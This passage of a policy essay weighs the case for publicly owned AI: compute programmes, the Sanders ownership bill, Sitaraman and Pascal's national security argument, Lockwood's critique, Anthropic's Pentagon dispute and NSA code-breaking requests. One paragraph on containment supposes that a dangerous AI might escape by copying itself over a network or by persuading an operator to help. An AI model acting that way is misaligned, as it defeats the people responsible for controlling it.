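In the second model, networked collaboration, the state pays and research institutions make the technical decisions. Canada, for example, supports a group of AI institutes that train specialists and help businesses adopt the technology. The third model is state-corporate fusion, which Sitaraman and Parek find in China and the United Arab Emirates. Members of the Emirati royal families invest in AI companies and head government agencies that shape the rules for them, so it is hard to tell whether a project serves the public or the investors.

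Only the fourth model is a public option in the full sense. Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure is a publicly run computing system that both companies and researchers can use, though it is small compared with the private clouds. Sitaraman and Parek prefer public options and research networks to the other two models because these build expertise outside the large companies, but they concede that both need steady funding over many years. Such funding can easily fall through, as it did in Britain in 2024, when a new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had announced.

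The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years to give researchers computing power, data and software. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a much smaller pilot in 2024 without that money and relied heavily on donations. Late that year, private companies supplied 16 of the 36 types of resource on offer, including computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The donors gain too, since a researcher who learns to work on Amazon's cloud may become a paying customer. Sitaraman and Parek report criticism that the programme could reinforce the dominance of the major cloud providers.

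NSF has since made the programme more permanent. In September 2026 it created an operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A month earlier it had launched a $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, which will start with ten hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). An even split would give each hub $10 million, enough to rent about 390 chips for a year at $2.90 per chip-hour, the price in the earlier rate-setting example.

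New York State has done more on its own. Its Empire AI project gives the state's universities a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo, where hydroelectric power is plentiful. The state initially put in $275 million, universities and private partners added $125 million, and in February 2025 the state announced another $90 million, for a total of $490 million. The first machines came online in October 2024. Only member institutions can use them, so startups can't rent time on them as they could in Japan.

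Switzerland has built a model as well as a computer. Its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, along with documentation of the training data and methods. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

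6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Anyone may download Apertus, but few people own hardware that can run a model of this size. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, runs Apertus and other open models on donated computing in several countries and offers them free on the web. Taylor and Tan, in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, want middle-sized countries to expand it. The Utility does well on the white paper's test of access but poorly on its test of permanence, because donors can stop giving. Each question also costs money to answer, so the Utility would need more donations as its use grew.

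Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that, in January 2026, users of the Hugging Face model hub were downloading a small version of Meta's Llama about 6 million times a month. They were downloading Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, 900,000 times a month, and a recent OLMo model, also from a nonprofit, 170,000 times. But CLAP, an audio model from the nonprofit LAION, had 14 million monthly downloads, and LAION trained its models on public supercomputers in Europe. Downloads are a crude measure of use, because one company's software may fetch the same file thousands of times. Still, these figures suggest that public supercomputers can support a leading product in a specialised field.

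### The difference in scale

In June 2026 Sam Altman and the governor of Michigan broke ground on a data centre complex in the town of Saline. Bridge Michigan puts its cost at $56 billion, which would be more than a hundred times the total that New York and its partners have announced for Empire AI.

Europe has spread public money thinly across many models. Tan and colleagues list separate projects for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, most of which relied on grants of time on public supercomputers. The resulting models worked in those languages, but no project had enough computing power to build a frontier model, one that matches the best in the world. European developers have since turned to models that cover many languages at once. The largest such project, OpenEuroLLM, brings together 20 institutions and recently received more than 10 million chip-hours on four supercomputers.

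That is a substantial amount, given that DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, its low-cost model of 2024. The comparison is loose, since the European machines use different chips and the consortium's allowance also has to cover experiments. OpenEuroLLM has so far released mainly small reference models, and Tan and colleagues, some of whom work on the project, call their quality "unremarkable" beside DeepSeek's and other leading open models. The new allowance could produce a better model, but probably not a frontier one, because the leading companies have advanced a long way since 2024. They also have engineers and sets of problems to train models on, which the allowance doesn't include.

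Public AI's *Airbus for AI* proposes that several countries pool money as well as computing to support a company modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker that grew into a rival to Boeing. However, an AI model may be out of date within a year, whereas Airbus could sell a new aircraft design for decades.

Whether the gap matters depends on the aim. A government that wants to hold down the price of the best models, or to have a substitute ready if their owners withdraw them, needs a model close to the frontier and enough chips to serve millions of people. Researchers who study how models work internally can do much of their work with open models on shared machines. Testing models in neglected languages and training civil servants to judge what they buy take even fewer resources. Vincent and colleagues warn that an uncompetitive public model may become irrelevant, but they think it could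 still help science and the setting of technical standards.

But smaller projects often rely on private companies' work. SEA-LION's developers adapted models from Meta and Google, and Tan and colleagues cite a report that Meta will release no more Llama models. A public body could keep using the old ones, but it would need another supplier, perhaps a Chinese one, to keep up. Tan and colleagues use such risks to answer critics who think cheap private models and commercial hosting already meet the need. Their answer is persuasive about the long run, but for now several companies are still releasing good open models, so a government can wait a while before paying for its own.

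### The ownership proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, proposed that the public own half of every large AI company. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. A model counts as large if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, so Apertus would fall slightly short. Each company would issue new shares to a public fund, without payment, until the government held half of its equity. For example, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

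A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. With half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal but would need other shareholders' support to pass one. The bill also forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate competing companies. This protects competition but is hard to reconcile with Sanders's hope that the public could slow AI down. Delaying new models at one company would let rivals pull ahead, while delaying them at every company might break the ban.

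According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would have to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days, whereas AT&T had about two years to give up its local telephone companies. The bill calls its requirement "structural separation", but it differs from the remedy that Narechania and Sitaraman propose. AI data centres and AI models would both count as AI businesses, so one company could keep both and go on favouring its own models.

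Sanders's office estimates that the fund could pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or more than $1,000 per person to begin with. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same amount on their half, so the companies would have to distribute about $700 billion a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged many of them are not yet profitable.

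The main objection is to the commission's power. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises this objection in its headline, and the concern should also trouble people who support the bill because they distrust concentrated power. The bill partly addresses this concern by limiting each party to four seats and requiring the commission to publish its votes. The $200 million threshold is a separate problem, because a startup just below it would have good reason to stop growing or to sell itself to a company that had already paid.

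BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Milder versions of the idea have wider support. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, and in June President Trump spoke of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. He had ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Columbia Gorge News reported in June 2026 that no such fund existed.

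Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who won a Senate seat in November, thinks shares alone aren't enough. He campaigned for both public ownership of AI companies and regulating them as utilities. He told Bridge Michigan that owning half the stock would not help if nobody enforced safety requirements and "something catastrophic happens". He has suggested bank supervision as a model, and seats for the public on company boards as an alternative to utility status. This is a campaign position rather than a bill, and he doesn't take office until January. A spokesman for Mallory McMorrow, one of his primary opponents, objected that utility regulation in Michigan is "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive". That is a fair complaint about setting rates, but El-Sayed's main concern is safety, and bank supervisors don't set the price of most loans.

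The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (no relation to the senator) want Democrats to adopt a broader programme. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, which The Guardian first published on 25 November, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose to curb the power of large technology companies, build AI that works for everyone, and give people control over where others use it. They would begin by requiring data centre developers to match their electricity use with new clean power and install energy storage. States that receive certain federal grants would have to make their cities sign binding agreements with developers that include a minimum payment for each megawatt-hour. The plan is not yet legislation, and is aimed at the Congress that meets in January and the 2028 presidential election.

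*Policy 101*, an earlier Harvard primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, recommends publicly owned computing, data and models, as well as more technical staff in government. The usual objection is that governments manage technology projects badly. Tan and colleagues accept that this concern is valid but point to public successes, including GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. Hubble is an awkward example because it reached orbit in 1990, seven years late, with a misshapen mirror that astronauts had to correct three years later. It went on to do superb science, but an AI model that arrived seven years late would be useless.

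## The national security case for public AI and its critics

The arguments for public AI so far have mostly concerned prices, access and research. In September 2024, Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, a former White House official who now teaches at Tufts University, added a military and diplomatic argument in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They argue that the United States would be safer with public AI systems and utility rules for private ones than if it relied on a few large companies.

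They reject the view, held by many people in Washington and Silicon Valley, that only America's biggest technology companies, its "national champions", can beat China in AI, so any regulation or antitrust suit that slows them helps China. Sam Altman made a similar argument in The Washington Post in July 2024, describing a choice between a future led by America and its allies and an authoritarian one. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has warned that breaking up American technology companies would let Chinese ones dominate. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, wrote in 2022 that he saw no evidence that monopolies hampered American innovation, and that a growing conflict with China was the wrong time to experiment with break-ups.

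This view has some merit, because the largest companies already have the chips and the engineers, and a failed reorganisation would be hard to undo. But it assumes that American companies act in the national interest. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that most of them operate in China, depend on Chinese manufacturing or have tried to enter the Chinese market. They add that the United States has export controls because a profitable sale can harm its security.

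As an alternative, they propose that the government build its own data centres and cloud, organise its data for training models, and hire many more AI specialists. They consider existing programmes inadequate. The Defense Department's shared AI platform, for example, was built by a contractor and runs on a private cloud. They would also subject private companies to structural separation, nondiscrimination rules and limits on foreign ownership.

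Foreign-ownership limits are common in older utility industries. US citizens must hold at least 75 percent of an American airline's voting shares and two-thirds of its board seats. Sitaraman and Pascal would apply similar rules to AI companies, with stricter ones for the layers that matter most to security. Such rules would be difficult to design. A strict citizenship rule for chip manufacturers would exclude TSMC, on which Nvidia depends. An ownership limit would also not cover some of the deals that worry Sitaraman and Pascal, such as Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in an Abu Dhabi AI company, because the American company was the buyer.

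### The four reasons

Sitaraman and Pascal first argue that public AI would increase innovation and make the government less dependent on its suppliers. They cite a long history of publicly funded inventions and the tendency of companies without competitors to stagnate and obstruct newcomers. Their example of dependence is Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk controls. In 2023 Musk acknowledged that he had withheld service to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Sitaraman and Pascal ask whether one person should be able to undermine American policy in a war. If the government had its own AI, it could do the work itself when a supplier refused or charged too much.

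The Starlink case shows the danger of dependence, but it doesn't show that the government needs its own network. When Musk refused in 2022, the Pentagon had no contract for Starlink's service in Ukraine. It signed one the following year, for far less than it would have cost to launch a second set of satellites. A public AI system would also need privately made chips, so the government would still depend on private suppliers.

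The second reason is that companies neglect work that earns little money. Sitaraman and Pascal write that technology companies have spent billions of dollars on choosing which videos and advertisements people see, but have put little effort into veterans' benefits. The government could hire contractors to fill such gaps, but defence contractors often deliver late and over budget, and the government keeps hiring them because it has few alternatives. Sitaraman and Pascal expect in-house teams to be cheaper and quicker, though they offer little evidence on speed. Veterans mainly need better applications, which a government team could build on a rented or open model. This reason is therefore a stronger case for hiring engineers than for building public data centres.

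Sitaraman and Pascal also want AI that is safe, respects rights and strengthens democracy, and they doubt that companies will provide it. They cite social media companies' failure to protect children, the mass collection of personal data, and global companies' compliance with authoritarian governments. They expect public AI to do better because it would answer to voters, Congress and the courts, and they hope other countries would copy it. But the companies' failings don't show that a government would behave better, and a government that misuses AI could do more harm because it also controls police and prosecutors.

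Finally, Sitaraman and Pascal think the government needs its own advanced models for safety research, because companies invest too little in research that benefits everyone. If a dangerous "superintelligence" ever appeared, Sitaraman and Pascal would want public employees to encounter it first, because they would probably work in a closed, classified facility, whereas a company would be tempted to release the system too early. The government also has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and secrets.

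Their point about early release is reasonable, although an agency racing China might feel similar pressure. The claim about containment is weaker. Guards and security clearances keep intruders away from a warhead, but a dangerous AI system might try to escape by copying itself over a network or persuading an operator to help. The government has also lost dangerous software before. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the National Security Agency. Other attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Secrecy would also weaken accountability. Sitaraman and Pascal count on media scrutiny to help keep officials in check, but journalists can't see inside a classified facility.

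### Bell Labs and the 1956 decree

Defenders of large technology companies often cite Bell Labs, the AT&T research division that invented the transistor in 1947. Sitaraman and Pascal give Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation as an example. AT&T was a monopoly, so Bell Labs seems to show that dominant companies can afford research that smaller ones can't. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that AT&T was a regulated monopoly and paid for the laboratory with the profits its regulators allowed. They acknowledge in a note that others, including the Columbia law professor Tim Wu, think competition produced more innovation than regulated monopoly did and prefer breaking up dominant companies.

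A 1956 legal settlement makes it possible to test part of this. The government had accused AT&T's Bell System of shutting other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market. The settlement, or consent decree, did not break up the company but required it to license all its existing patents royalty-free, including those unrelated to telephones. To study how other inventors used these patents, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents and closely matched patents that Bell didn't own. General trends in invention should affect both groups, so a gap that opens after the decree is probably due to it.

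In an earlier version of the study, from 2017, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the decree raised follow-on innovation, measured by citations to Bell's patents, by 17 percent. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. The effect lasted, but it appeared only outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues infer that free patents didn't help much in a market where Bell could still exclude rivals.

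These results count against the national champions argument, because Bell's control of its patents had held back other inventors. They also weaken Sitaraman and Pascal's answer, since AT&T was already a regulated monopoly before 1956. The lack of any effect in telecommunications suggests that licensing has to be combined with separation or a break-up, although the decree tested neither. The study can't show whether Bell Labs would have invented as much without a monopoly's profits. Those profits may have helped pay for the transistor, while open licences helped other companies use it.

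### Lockwood's critique

In October 2024, Glenn Lockwood went through Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He worked in the AI infrastructure business, which a public system might compete with or buy from, and had previously been a contractor in government supercomputing. He said he was not an expert in AI or policy.

Lockwood's main objection is about staff. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he replies that no such people exist in AI. The government would have to pay leading researchers more than the president's $400,000 salary and ask them to work in a slow bureaucracy. The best reply comes from one of his own examples, Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Department of Energy owns the laboratory, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs it and employs the staff, so federal pay scales don't apply. Such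 a laboratory could recruit good engineers, though it still couldn't match the highest salaries at AI companies.

Lockwood also thinks the paper ignores successful partnerships. Federal science agencies have worked for decades with companies such as IBM and HPE, which build their supercomputers. Much AI software is also open source, including PyTorch, which is widely used to train models. He is right that a public system needn't make everything itself. But when the government owns a laboratory, it can replace the contractor and keep the machines, which it can't do when it rents a company's cloud. The laboratories Lockwood defends are therefore fairly close to what Sitaraman and Pascal want.

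Lockwood argues that the government can't realistically afford to compete with the largest AI companies in training frontier models. The Biden administration requested $455 million for the Department of Energy's AI initiative, which is less than 1 percent of the price of the Saline data centre. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid-19 vaccines, as proof that the government can do great things quickly. Lockwood answers that the government has succeeded where private companies saw no profit, as with the moon landings. Warp Speed is an exception, but the government mostly paid private companies to develop and make the vaccines, which is closer to the partnerships he recommends. His objection is stronger against a public frontier model than against a smaller system for testing private models or handling sensitive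 data.

He also asks what would happen to the machines when Congress fails to pass a budget. The federal shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days. If 100,000 chips worth $2.90 an hour had stood idle for that long, the loss would have been about $300 million. A public AI body could protect itself by earning its own income, as the Tennessee Valley Authority does by selling electricity, but it would need paying customers.

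Lockwood finds it absurd to call AI uncompetitive when so many of its workers work more than 60 hours a week. His objection is fair for models but less so for chips and cloud computing, and he asks what anyone would do about TSMC. He also points out that a water company can't leave its customers, whereas AI companies could move to countries with lighter rules. American regulators could still apply their rules to anyone selling to American customers, and a data centre is hard to move once built, though researchers can leave more easily.

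Lockwood rejects the comparison with railroads and coal because each of those was useful without the other, whereas a data centre is useless without chips. But this dependence gives a supplier power over its customers, which strengthens the case for regulation. He also observes that Intel, which designs and manufactures chips, has done worse than Nvidia, which only designs them. If integration is a handicap, separation should do companies little harm.

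On containment, Lockwood says AI companies guard their facilities at least as well as the government guards classified data centres. He thinks no company would offer a superintelligence to the public straight away, partly because it would cost so much to run. He gives no more evidence for this than Sitaraman and Pascal give for their view. Intelligence officials seem less confident in the companies. VandeHei's Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that some fear China could steal the companies' research on breaking encryption.

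### The risk of abuse by the state

A government with its own AI could use it to spy on its citizens or stay in power. Reading the private messages of millions of people once required thousands of analysts, any of whom might have refused or gone to a journalist. An AI system could do much of that work with a small staff. Officials could also search tax and benefit records for ways to punish opponents, or adjust a public chatbot to favour the governing party. Lockwood ridicules the claim that public AI would be "free from conflicts of interest", pointing to how American politicians fund their campaigns.

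Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the federal government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected personal data in bulk. They therefore want strict privacy rules and independent oversight to accompany public AI, but they give few details and don't say which agency would run it. Oversight can also disappear quickly. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it with too few members to act. Limits that Congress wrote into law and courts could enforce would be harder to remove. Keeping computing for researchers separate from the police and intelligence agencies would also help.

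Supporters of public AI can reply that governments already buy AI from private companies, so they can abuse it even without public ownership. Public ownership increases the risk of abuse mainly where a private supplier would have refused to help.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Sitaraman and Pascal warned in 2024 that a contractor might withhold its products over a political or policy disagreement. Lockwood asked, "When has a major tech firm ever done this?" and said he couldn't picture a successful company doing so. But in 2018 Google had declined to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested, and a much bigger dispute began in early 2026.

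Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to include "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept this wording and that the company refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

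Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the administration had illegally retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse wrote in November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case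 Next?*, 2026).

The dispute supports Sitaraman and Pascal in one respect. If the government had owned a comparable model, no supplier could have restricted its use. Instead, a private company set limits the military found unacceptable, and the military gave itself up to six months to remove the company's products. Katsas's concern about operations failing resembles Sitaraman and Pascal's argument about dependence.

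But Anthropic's terms also protected Americans from mass surveillance, and a publicly owned model would not have had those terms. Congress could write the same limits into law for both public and private systems, but until it does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few checks available. The removal order also suggests that the department expected to manage without Claude. If so, having several competing suppliers may give it enough independence.

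A nondiscrimination rule would not clearly have settled the dispute, because Anthropic was already offering the department looser terms than its other customers had. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) proposes a compromise in which companies lead innovation and governments keep the final decision on national security. Contracts between them would provide for audits, incident reports and enforceable remedies. The contracts would also limit the scope of use, but Anthropic and Hegseth couldn't agree on that scope.

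### The NSA and code-breaking research

Later in 2026, the government wanted AI companies to hold back. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the companies reported them to the government. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026).

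The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports a request to pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement describes restricted access to the findings but doesn't mention a pause. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

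This episode is better evidence for public control of risky work than anything Sitaraman and Pascal had in 2024. Private companies made discoveries of great military value, and the government learned of them because the companies disclosed them. In a public laboratory, officials would have known from the start. The episode also complicates the national champions argument, because some officials wanted restraint partly out of fear that China would steal the results.

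But if the Reuters report is right, the NSA got its pause without owning a frontier model. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models, so the government already has some of the expertise that Lockwood thought it couldn't recruit. A public laboratory under the NSA might also keep useful security flaws secret. WannaCry exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had used for years before it warned the company.

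Reuters reports that the NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these measures would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman has said that the government is right to make such decisions about encryption. VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A power company can usually read the rules that bind it, argue its case at a public hearing that its customers can attend, and appeal to a court. AI companies and the public have none of these protections when an intelligence agency makes confidential requests.
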